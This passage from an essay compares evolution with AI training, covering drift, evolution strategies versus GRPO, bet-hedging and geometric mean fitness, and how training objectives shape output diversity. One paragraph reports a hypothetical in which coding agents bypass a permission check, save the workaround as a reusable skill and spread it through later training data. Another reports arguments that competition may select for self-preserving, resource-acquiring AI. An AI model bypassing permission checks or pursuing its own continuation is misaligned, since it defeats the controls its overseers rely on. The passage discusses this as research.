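| Lowers fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% or more | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

The average fitness of a mutant was almost the same in both groups, about 0.61, so the small populations had gained no mutational robustness by this common measure. The mutations they had lost were mostly mildly harmful ones, the kind that drift can spread.

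To test resistance to drift, LaBar and Adami used each program to start ten populations of 50 and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. Programs that had originally evolved in small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, compared with 6% for those from large populations. Programs from small populations also had fewer mildly harmful mutations than equally fit programs from large ones. This suggests that their resistance to drift wasn't only a result of having stopped partway up the same fitness peaks, where there is less fitness to lose.

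LaBar and Adami conclude that drift robustness is not adaptive. In survival of the flattest, robust types outcompete fragile ones, but drift robustness can arise without that competition. A small population that reaches a fragile fitness peak loses fitness again as harmful mutations build up, so it stays only on peaks it can maintain. A control run supports this explanation. When the researchers blocked all harmful mutations, which prevented this loss, small populations reached a fitness of 2.05, and their programs later lost 5% in the drift test.

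This resembles survivorship, except that designs disappear within a single population's history instead of whole lineages dying out. The resulting programs also do not look much like hedges. A helpful mutation that halved the chance of a harmful but survivable mutation had spread in 22 of the small populations and only 4 of the large ones. Each of these helpful mutations also made lethal mutations more likely.

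The effect requires a landscape with several peaks of both kinds and routes between them. LaBar and Adami suggest looking for it in organisms whose populations repeatedly shrink to a few individuals, such as RNA viruses and the bacteria that live inside insects. Proteins in one such bacterium, *Buchnera*, resist drift unusually well, but as of 2017 nobody had compared organisms systematically.

### Drift and batch noise

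The comparison with temperature suggests a parallel between drift and batch noise in SGD. Larger batches average out more of the noise, much as larger populations average out luck in reproduction. If batch noise acted like heat, results about small populations might apply to networks trained with small batches.

The parallel is limited because population size sets one temperature for the whole landscape, whereas batch noise varies from place to place. Wu and colleagues found that batch noise is strongest in sharp directions and fades as the loss approaches zero. No single temperature describes such noise, so there is no reason to expect a network to divide its time among designs as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Even in biology, *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* distinguishes population size from "evolutionary temperature", because equating the two is justified only while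 the environment's properties stay fixed.

Engineers also usually shrink the step size toward the end of training, which reduces the random movement. In the Boltzmann formula, drift weakens in the same way only if the population grows.

The most consequential difference between evolution and gradient descent is how they handle changes that don't affect performance. Mutations that don't alter fitness still spread by chance, so a population's genes keep changing even without selection for or against those changes. Gradient descent doesn't move a network in directions where the loss is flat, because the gradient has no component in those directions, though evolution strategies (ES) do.

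### Evolution strategies as a random walk

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO on a Qwen3 language model with about 4 billion weights. They trained it on four tasks in turn: Countdown number puzzles, math problems, chemistry questions and yes-or-no questions about a text. The two methods reached similar accuracy on individual tasks but changed the weights in very different ways.

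Each ES update is an average of the random changes in N noisy copies, with each change counted according to its copy's score. Consider a weight that has no effect on the task. Its random changes are unrelated to the scores, so what remains is an average of N random numbers, which is small but rarely zero. The weight takes a random step of about α/√N, where α is the step size. Over many rounds, such steps add up to a random walk, and

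squared weight change = α²dT / N

where d is the number of weights, T is the number of rounds, and the left-hand side adds up the squared changes of all the weights.

The researchers used α = 0.00075, 30 copies per round and 100 rounds per task. With 4 billion weights, the formula gives 7,500, whose square root is about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. The agreement holds for the rest of the sequence too:

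| After training on | Predicted distance, ES | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Math | 122 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading | 173 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula contains nothing about puzzles or chemistry, so nearly all of the movement under ES was random. The model learned anyway because the useful part of each step points in roughly the same direction and accumulates, while the random part lies mostly in directions that do not affect the task. Hoy and colleagues tested networks at points on the straight line between the ES and GRPO results, and accuracy stayed close to or above what the two ends would suggest. The model evidently had a very large flat region around it before either method began, which is a case of intrinsic robustness.

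The N in the formula affects the network much as population size affects drift. With 3,000 copies per round instead of 30, the network would wander only a tenth as far. In organisms, random changes in a gene's frequency also shrink with the square root of the population size.

GRPO, which follows gradients, wandered far less than ES. It left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2–4% under ES. The theory idealizes GRPO as gradient descent without noise, but gradient training may not move in a straight line. Hoy and colleagues note that other researchers have seen movement resembling a random walk in networks trained with SGD, as well as in the evolution of H3N2 influenza.

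### Abilities that nothing maintains

Random movement that is harmless to the rewarded task can damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues tracked their model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that was not among the training tasks. Over the four rounds of training, ES lowered the score from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%.

Under ES, newly learned skills also decayed once training moved on. In a repeat of the experiment on a smaller Llama model, ES raised accuracy on Countdown from 2.4% to 37.4%. It then fell to 34.9%, 29.3% and finally 20.3% as training continued on the other three tasks. Under GRPO, it stayed near 40%. The researchers ran this version only once with each method.

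In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tracked the decay within a single run. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and repeatedly measured its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions. Under ES, the model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling afterward, to about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score hardly changed. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

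Organisms lose unused abilities in two ways. If keeping an ability reduces survival or reproduction, selection removes it, as with the swimming genes of *E. coli* in a shaken flask. If keeping it has almost no effect on either, mutations still occasionally break its genes, and selection doesn't remove the broken copies, so they can spread by drift.

Forgetting under ES looks more like drift. The HellaSwag score kept falling even after the model had almost nothing left to gain on Countdown, so the loss was not a trade-off for a better Countdown score. Hoy and colleagues also pushed their final model's weights further in the direction of the ES changes, which hurt general abilities about as much as pushing them in a random direction.

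The likeness is limited because abilities in a network share weights, so practice on one task can improve another. A bacterium that gets better at digesting sugar is unlikely to repair a broken swimming gene as a result. In the main experiment, accuracy on chemistry rose from 63% to about 69% under ES before chemistry training began. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES improved the model's score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

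Abdi and colleagues tracked only one old ability and used just 30 copies per round, which makes the random walk large. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Qiu and colleagues, who found that ES, at its lower noise level, changed a model's behavior less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues partly reconcile the two results. They found that ES changed the model's answers on Countdown, the trained task, less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38 on their measure). But ES had more side effects relative to the change on Countdown. The average change on untrained tasks was about half the change on Countdown under ES, compared with about a quarter under GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely between runs.

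Noise in the weights therefore favors one kind of hedge, rewarded behavior that survives small changes to the weights. It works against another kind, which keeps abilities for conditions that are absent now, because it erodes abilities that the current reward does not test. In both organisms and ES, such abilities last only if something continues to use or at least test them.

### Where AI systems form populations

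An ordinary training run has no population. Developers often spread the work over thousands of processors, each with its own copy of the network, but the processors pool their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The run has no competing variants, no recombination of parts from two parents, and no separate groups that could drift apart and later compete. Evolution strategies (ES) do produce variants, but they merge the variants' changes into a single network at the end of every round, so no variant has descendants of its own.

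Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Outside the individual training run, AI systems can have all of these.

| Where | What varies | What the next version inherits | What decides which variant spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single SGD run | Nothing, since there is one network | Its weights | No competition |
| A single ES run | Noisy copies of one network | A combination of all the copies' changes | Reward, through the weight each change gets |
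| Runs within one company | Data, settings, random starting weights | The recipe, sometimes the weights | Test results |
| Products on the market | Families of models | The recipe, sometimes the weights | Users' choices, revenue and computing power |
| Agents that store changes | Skills, memories, program code | Whatever the agent or its operator keeps | Scores on tasks |

When a company compares a few training runs, measurement error acts like drift. Suppose one model would answer 70.5% of all possible test questions correctly and another 70%. If each answers its own random set of 1,000 questions, the worse model scores higher about 40% of the time. Small differences in quality then have little influence on which model the company keeps. Developers, unlike organisms, can reduce the role of luck by testing more. With 100,000 questions each, the worse model would score higher less than 1%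 of the time.

Selection among runs may also contribute less to a design than what happens within each run. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a population whose environment suddenly changes, leaving only one individual in 10,000 with the best behavior for the new conditions. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to reduce the growth it loses through poor adaptation by 99%. If individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, it needs about 22. If they also try one variation of their behavior per generation before learning, it needs about six. As learning makes the lineages more alike, selection has less to act on. Trained networks can pass on what they have learned directly, because developers can copy the weights. The numbers depend on the assumed learning rate, and the model includes neither mutation nor drift.

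Agents that modify themselves are closer to a biological population. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the same paper describes, agents rewrite their own code, a test scores the results, and later generations build on the successful changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give an example of how an unwanted trait could spread this way. Two coding agents each find a workaround that bypasses a permission check. One keeps no record of it, so the problem ends with that task. The other earns a high score, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and applies it to later jobs. A new model trained on records of those jobs may then learn to use the workaround too.

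In this example, the agent's attempts provide variation, the score provides selection, and inheritance happens first through a stored file and then through training data. The workaround can also pass to an unrelated model that trains on the records, much as some bacteria pick up genes from other species.

Copying alone doesn't guarantee selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that copy their own code, sometimes with inheritable errors. But the first version already copied itself so well that selection had little to improve. To study selection, the researchers had to deliberately build a bad copier and let it evolve in a population.

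### Competition between lineages of models

The widest kind of competition is between different companies' products. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers can favor systems that tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this kind of selection.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a group of individuals that share an inheritable way of behaving, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year. Lineages reproduce by earning money and attention, which bring them more computing power. Some kinds of behavior become more common, though nothing in Lo and Zhao's model wants to reproduce.

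An individual in the model can use all its resources for its own growth or use some of them to help people. Helping slows growth, so selection eliminates it if everyone benefits equally from its effects. Helping can persist if failures sometimes strike whole lineages at once and people then prefer to restore the systems that helped them. Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations, helping reduces an individual's growth by 5%, people always identify the helpful systems, and no system can recover unless people restore it. The fastest-growing lineage then helps 40% of the time. If people restore systems without regard to their behavior, the fastest-growing lineage never helps.

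Lo and Zhao also calculate what happens if people make systems helpful by controlling which ones get copied, then stop favoring helpful ones. With the same 5% reproductive disadvantage, the number of fully helpful individuals relative to purely self-serving ones falls to about 8% of its previous level in 50 generations. In this model, selection removes helpfulness because it reduces reproduction, just as selection removed the swimming genes in the flask. The forgetting seen under ES has a different cause.

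Drift plays no part in these results because Lo and Zhao treat every lineage as infinitely large. A popular model may run as millions of copies, but chance events average out only if they affect each copy independently, and copies of one model share their weights and their owner. A lawsuit or a failed funding round could end a whole family of models, however good they are. With perhaps a dozen serious competitors, the effective population may be closer to twelve than to millions, so small differences in quality may have little effect on which families survive. Lo and Zhao also leave out selection through the organizations that develop AI, although these organizations currently decide which systems to copy.

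*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives, which is the design's fitness. Biological mutations are small, undirected and roughly reversible, but a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore replaces the usual fitness landscape with a branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

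On this tree, average fitness need not rise and can fall to zero, because a design need not produce good successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. The locked copies preserve each success while other branches continue to produce new designs. This model has no drift either, because it tracks exact shares of the population instead of counting individuals.

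Copying a model's weights exactly also removes the usual reason for mutational robustness to evolve. Survival of the flattest depends on organisms being unable to stop mutating, but a model on a sharp peak loses nothing when it spreads through exact copies. Competition between companies could still favor models that cope with unfamiliar users or new laws, since these affect how well a model performs, but it gives developers little reason to prefer a model whose weights could withstand random damage.

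## When does selection reward hedging, and does AI training maximize the same quantity?

Selection rewards hedging when growth multiplies over generations and bad conditions affect a whole lineage at once. The lineage with the highest geometric mean fitness then usually comes to dominate, and a lineage can often raise its geometric mean by hedging, even if this lowers its ordinary average fitness. Language model pretraining maximizes a quantity with the same mathematical form as geometric mean fitness. Standard RL maximizes an ordinary average, which favors always choosing the best option.

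### Growth that multiplies

Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, imagine a population that either doubles or shrinks to a third of its size each generation, with equal chances. The average growth factor is (2 + 1/3)/2, or 7/6, yet the population typically shrinks. A typical run of 20 generations contains ten doublings and ten reductions to a third, which together multiply the population by about 0.017, so a population of 1,000 ends with about 17 members. The average over all possible runs is about 22,000, because a few very lucky runs produce enormous populations.

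The geometric mean describes the typical run. It multiplies the growth factors together, each raised to the power of its probability:

geometric mean = 2^(1/2) × (1/3)^(1/2) ≈ 0.82

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the factors. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a factor approaches zero, one disastrous generation can outweigh several good ones.

*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) revisits an example in which a lineage divides its offspring between two habitats. Habitat 1 multiplies the number of offspring there by 0.7 in a bad generation (probability 1/3) and by 1.2 in a good one (probability 2/3). Habitat 2 always multiplies the number there by 0.98.

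| Share in habitat 1 | Bad generation | Good generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9800 |
| 80% | 0.756 | 1.156 | 1.023 | 1.0034 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 1.200 | 1.033 | 1.0027 |

A lineage that puts all its offspring in habitat 1 has the highest arithmetic mean, but one that puts a fifth of them in habitat 2 typically grows faster. Over 1,000 generations, the typical increase is about 30-fold for the divided lineage and 14-fold for the undivided one. Habitat 2 could not sustain a population by itself, but using it helps because it reduces the lineage's losses in bad generations. The geometric mean is highest with about 85% of offspring in habitat 1, though it is barely higher than at 80%.

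Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging only if it raises geometric mean fitness and lowers arithmetic mean fitness. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) distinguish two forms in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. In diversifying bet-hedging, a lineage produces different kinds of individual, such as dormant and sprouting seeds. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy.

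Playing safe can also be a form of insurance that raises the ordinary average. A small bird in winter escapes predators more easily if it is light, but it needs enough fat to survive the night. Slightly too much fat makes it a little less agile, while slightly too little can kill it. When night temperatures vary, the bird therefore does better on average by carrying extra fat. We can explain this caution without multiplying fitness over generations.

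### What bet-hedging needs

Selection favors bet-hedging when the members of a lineage share the same risk. If each member faces a separate risk, good and bad luck largely cancel out within a generation, and the lineage grows at a rate close to the arithmetic mean of its members' fitness.

Overton and Sharkey (2021) show in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* that the number of competitors also matters. In their model, an organism dies at random, and its neighbors compete for the vacant place with chances proportional to their fitness. Suppose a hedger always has a fitness of 0.9, while a risk-taker has 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. When one hedger competes with one risk-taker, the hedger always wins if the risk-taker has 0 and wins 31% of the time if the risk-taker has 2, so the hedger wins 66% of the time overall.

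If 100 hedgers compete with 100 risk-takers for one place and each risk-taker's luck is independent, the risk-takers' total fitness stays close to 100, and a hedger takes the place only about 47% of the time. If all the risk-takers share the same luck, the figure returns to 66%.

Older models of well-mixed populations implied that organisms would not evolve to hedge against individual risk unless the population was tiny. Overton and Sharkey find that such hedging can evolve in a population of any size if each organism competes with only a few neighbors. This might explain puzzling behavior such as that of female sierra dome spiders, which mate with the winner of a fight and then with other males chosen at random. The extra matings may protect them if all the fighters were weak.

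Bet-hedging also requires gains and losses to multiply. In many activities they mostly add up, as when an animal collects food over a season. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, compare a safe option that always yields 1.8 with a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chances, an average of 2. Gains add within a lifetime and multiply across generations. If all members of a lineage share the same luck and make one choice per lifetime, the risky option has a geometric mean of only 0.87. With five choices per lifetime it is 1.78 per choice, still just below the safe option, and with ten it is 1.91, which is above it. The mean rises because good and bad luck partly average out within a lifetime, before the totals multiply across generations.

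Finally, there must be no cheap and reliable cue to what is coming. Lacoste and colleagues illustrate this with persisters, the dormant bacteria that survive antibiotics. In their simplified model, a growing cell divides in two when there is no antibiotic and dies when there is. A dormant cell always survives but never divides. If the antibiotic appears in a fraction p of generations and a fraction u of cells is dormant,

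average log growth = p × ln(u) + (1 − p) × ln(2 − u)

Long-run growth is greatest at u = 2p, as long as p is below one half. If the antibiotic appears in 5% of generations, the population does best with 10% of its cells dormant. It then grows by a typical factor of about 1.64 per generation. A population with no dormant cells has a higher arithmetic mean growth factor, 1.9 against 1.81, but the first dose kills all of it.

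Cells that could detect the antibiotic in time would do better still, since all of them could grow until it arrived. But a sensor takes resources to build and run, and if the danger is rare, the benefit may be too small to make up for them. Imperfect sensors can also produce some hedging. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, point out that individuals with noisy sensors respond differently to the same cue, so the population diversifies without a separate mechanism.

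These conditions are hard to check in nature. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) says that biologists often cannot tell whether varied behavior comes from genetically identical organisms randomizing or from genetically different organisms suited to different environments.

### Growth and survival

Okabe and colleagues challenge the assumption that a lineage with a higher geometric mean is more likely to survive. They simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and could die out, which the smooth formula does not allow. In one comparison, three populations had the same geometric mean, about 0.775. Each generation, the size of the steadiest population was multiplied by 0.8 or 0.75, and that of the most variable by 0.5 or 1.2. After about 15 generations, the most variable population was the most likely to still be alive.

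All three were shrinking, and a shrinking population lasts only if it has a lucky run, which variation makes more likely. In another comparison, a hedger with factors of 0.8 and 0.79 survived more often than a specialist with factors of 0.6 and 1.0 for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, the specialist had survived more often, even though the hedger had the higher geometric mean.

The reversal was so slight that Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulated histories to confirm it, and both populations were almost certain to die out anyway. In their simulations of the two-habitat example, dividing the offspring was still the better strategy, although the best division depended on how many generations they counted. They conclude that the geometric mean remains a useful guideline but does not correspond exactly to survival.

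Luck also takes a long time to average out. Lacoste and colleagues estimate that a growth trend outweighs luck only after about (σ/Λ)² generations, where Λ is the average log growth per generation and σ is its standard deviation. In the two-habitat example, the divided lineage gains about 0.075% per generation on the undivided one. For that gap, the rule gives about 5,000 generations, and until then the undivided lineage can easily be ahead. Because of drift, an advantage this small also has little effect in a population much smaller than about 1,300.

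Tal and Tran offer a partial defense of the geometric mean. They score a strategy by its chance of outgrowing a rival within a fixed number of generations without first dying out. The strategy with the highest geometric mean is the only one that is the best reply to itself, so once every lineage uses it, no lineage gains by switching. This holds for both short and long contests, provided that the risk of extinction is low and the lineages' starting sizes vary at random. Against a particular rival, however, another strategy is sometimes better.

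### Proportional betting

In 1956 J. L. Kelly worked out how a gambler who reinvests all their money should divide it among the horses in a long series of races. Biologists use the same mathematics by treating each environment as a horse and each type of offspring as a bet.

Suppose that each type thrives in one environment and dies in all others. Environment i occurs with probability pᵢ, the lineage makes a share qᵢ of its offspring the matching type, and each survivor leaves oᵢ offspring. When environment i occurs, the lineage multiplies by oᵢqᵢ, so

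average log growth = Σ pᵢ ln(oᵢqᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln(oᵢ) + Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ)

The lineage cannot change the first sum by choosing its shares, so only the second matters. With two environments, the second sum is

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = p. The shares should therefore match the probabilities of the environments, regardless of the size of the payoffs oᵢ. If 60% of years are wet, 60% of the seeds should be of the wet-year type.

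For any number of environments, Tal and Tran write the second sum as

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ) = −H(p) − D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the environment is, and no choice of shares can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) measures the mismatch between the probabilities and the shares. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise.

The entropy term is the loss in log growth rate from having no cue. When 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry, the term is 0.673, so even the best hedger multiplies only about half as much per generation as a lineage that could foresee every year.

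Proportional betting stops being optimal when a type can survive outside the environment it is suited to. Dormant bacteria survive with or without the antibiotic, so the best share of dormant cells is twice the probability that the antibiotic appears.

### Log loss in pretraining

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If word i follows a certain text with frequency pᵢ and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the average loss is

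log loss = −Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ)

This is the second part of Kelly's growth formula with the sign reversed, so minimizing it has the same solution, which is to match the frequencies. If a question in the training data has answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, the best possible model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

The likeness also holds for whole texts, because the probability a model gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each word in turn. A single zero makes the product zero, just as one dry year destroys a lineage with no dry-year seeds. Log loss is then infinite, so pretraining pushes models very strongly away from ruling out anything that occurs in the data.

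The model can also use the preceding text as a cue, so it needs to hedge only over what that text leaves open, which is very little after "two plus two equals." Real networks only approximate the ideal frequencies, and their hedging covers the kinds of text they trained on, which may not resemble the situations in which they are later used.

### Expected reward in reinforcement learning

Standard RL maximizes expected reward, the reward for each answer multiplied by the probability that the model gives it:

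expected reward = Σ π(a) × r(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of answer a and r(a) is its average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. If it answers A with probability q,

expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Expected reward is linear in q, so it is highest at the endpoint where the model always answers A. With many possible answers, expected reward is still linear in their probabilities, so a model can always maximize it by putting all the probability on one best answer.

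The table compares the two training objectives with the growth of a lineage. In the biological case, 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry. A seed whose type matches the year leaves three offspring, while a seed of the other type leaves none.

| Share of wet-year seeds, or probability of A | Geometric mean growth | Log loss | Arithmetic mean growth | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.693 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
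| 60% | 1.53 | 0.673 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 0.778 | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 1.80 | 0.60 |

Geometric mean growth is always 3 × exp(−log loss), and arithmetic mean growth is always three times the expected reward. Pretraining minimizes log loss, so its optimum is 60/40, the same as the bet-hedging lineage's. RL maximizes expected reward, so its optimum is 100/0, where the lineage dies out in the first dry year. But a model that gives a wrong answer loses one reward and goes on to the next problem. Its rewards add up over a huge number of separate attempts, as food does for an animal that makes many foraging choices.

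Maximizing expected reward can still favor caution as a form of insurance. A robot walking along a ledge with slightly unsteady steps gets more reward on average if it keeps away from the edge. RL can therefore produce careful behavior, but it does not reward spreading bets for its own sake.

When two answers are equally good, expected reward is indifferent between them, yet training may still favor one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized form of training in which

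growth of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ × advantageᵢ − pⱼ × advantageⱼ

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other half of the time. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, both right answers have an advantage of 0.5. But the push each receives is its probability times its advantage, so the more common one gets the stronger push (0.15 against 0.10) and its lead grows.

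Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable and exponentially fast. The claim about speed looks too strong for equally good answers, because the advantage of right answers approaches zero as wrong ones disappear, and the drift among the right answers slows.

Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by the probability of that answer, which makes the model's probabilities proportional to the rewards. With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives the 60/40 split again. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarding regions. GRPO, even with an added bonus for randomness, settled mostly on one region, while the modified version covered all of them.

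### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty to RL that grows as the model moves away from its starting behavior. The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the new model from the starting model π₀, multiplied by a strength β:

objective = Σ π(a) r(a) − β × Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The penalty makes the objective curved, so the optimum need not lie at an end. Raising π(a) slightly changes the objective at a rate of r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. Solving for π gives

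π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that the model cannot collapse, because every answer that the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. However, that probability can be negligible when β is small. If the model starts at 60/40 between answers A and B, and their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, A ends up with 65% when β is 1 and 92% when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, B has about one chance in 700 million.

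Under the formula, answers with equal rewards also keep their original proportions, so if one right answer starts out ten times as likely as another, it stays ten times as likely. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reinforcement bias, since the likelier answer gains more probability in absolute terms.

They also identify a selection bias, which does change the proportions. Training can reward only the answers the model produces. In 16 attempts, a right answer with a probability of 30% almost always appears at least once, while one with a probability of 1% fails to appear 85% of the time. Training may then treat the rare right answer like a wrong one. Similarly, a small population often loses a rare but useful mutation by chance.

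Gai and colleagues reduce the reward for right answers that the starting model already found likely. They either leave the reward for wrong answers unchanged or adjust it in the opposite direction. This method improved both accuracy on a single try and the chance of at least one success in many tries. Encouraging randomness across all answers improved results on the Countdown puzzle, which has many solutions, but worsened them on a set of math problems that have few solutions.

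The direction of the penalty also matters. The standard form averages over the new model's answers, so it barely increases when the new model stops giving a particular answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reverse the penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*, averaging over the starting model's answers instead. Apart from a constant, the reversed penalty is log loss on the starting model's text, so it pushes the new model toward proportional betting on the starting model's answers.

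Li and colleagues found that models trained with the standard penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method applied the reversed penalty to problems that the starting model did well on, and no penalty to harder ones. It beat GRPO on both single and multiple tries.

### Where language models lose diversity

From the mathematics, one might expect RL to cause most of the loss of variety in finished language models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data and intermediate versions. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers from versions with 7 billion weights and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

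After pretraining, most Olmo 3 models learn to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), and then go through RL. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to RL. The table gives changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

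| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity, although it normally uses log loss, the objective that rewards proportional betting. Log loss trains a model to match its data, and the example answers for the Think models came from only two other language models. A plant lineage that matched its seeds to the weather of two unusually similar decades would become just as narrow. The Instruct models trained on examples from more sources and lost less diversity at this stage, even though their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.

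These results don't rule out RL as a cause of lost diversity. On grade-school math problems, the RL stage removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct model, probably because the reward concentrated its answers on one dominant method. The Think models had little diversity left to lose when RL began. RL-Zero models kept their diversity but solved only 50–61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 93% for Think. In addition, Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models whose training differed in several ways, so they cannot attribute the differences in diversity to the data alone.

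Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% on one programming test. On questions about values, where a range of answers may be legitimate, the Think models lost almost four-fifths of their diversity.

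In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) suggests another way that RL can narrow a model's outputs. Language models represent different pieces of text in rather similar ways, so when RL rewards a word in one context, it tends to make that word more likely in other contexts too. Because the model generated the rewarded words itself, training strengthens tendencies it already had.

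### Rewarding the best of several tries

RL can favor hedging if developers change what they reward. Suppose a model gets k tries at each problem and earns the reward if at least one succeeds. Method A works on 60% of problems, method B works on the other 40%, and the model cannot tell which kind of problem it faces. If it uses A with probability q on each try,

chance of success = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)^k) + 0.4 × (1 − q^k)

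With one try, it should always use A, as before. With two tries, always using A still succeeds on only 60% of problems, while using A 60% of the time succeeds on 76%. Setting the slope to zero gives

(q/(1 − q))^(k − 1) = 0.6/0.4

For two tries the best q is exactly 60%, the same as in proportional betting. For eight tries it is about 51%, because the model can use the less likely method on nearly half its tries and still almost certainly try the more likely one at least once.

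As in biology, this depends on shared risk. All the tries face the same problem, just as all of a plant's seeds face the same year. If each try with A instead had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of two tries with A would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 76% for one try with each method. The model should then use A every time, however many tries it has.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, developed a practical way to train a model for the best of k tries. They tested it on competition math problems with Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. Training for the best of eight tries instead of one raised the share of problems solved within 16 tries from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered the share solved on a single try from 22.2% to 20.7%. This traded some average performance for a better chance that at least one try in a group would succeed.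 They also report that starting with a large k and lowering it during training often improved results over many tries while keeping single-try performance strong.

Rivoire and Leibler note that an investor can choose what quantity to maximize, whereas in a biological population births and deaths determine it. AI developers, like investors, can choose. The same network can learn to spread its bets or to concentrate them, depending on whether they train it with log loss, expected reward or the best of several tries.

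### Hedging over answers and hedging over goals

All these objectives concern how varied a model's outputs are. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time may have one goal, several or none. A pretrained model will continue a miser's diary with miserly plans and a saint's diary with saintly ones, because both kinds of writing occur in its data. This variety does not show what the model would pursue as an agent. An agent with a single fixed goal might also try many methods, particularly when it has several tries and doesn't know which method will work.

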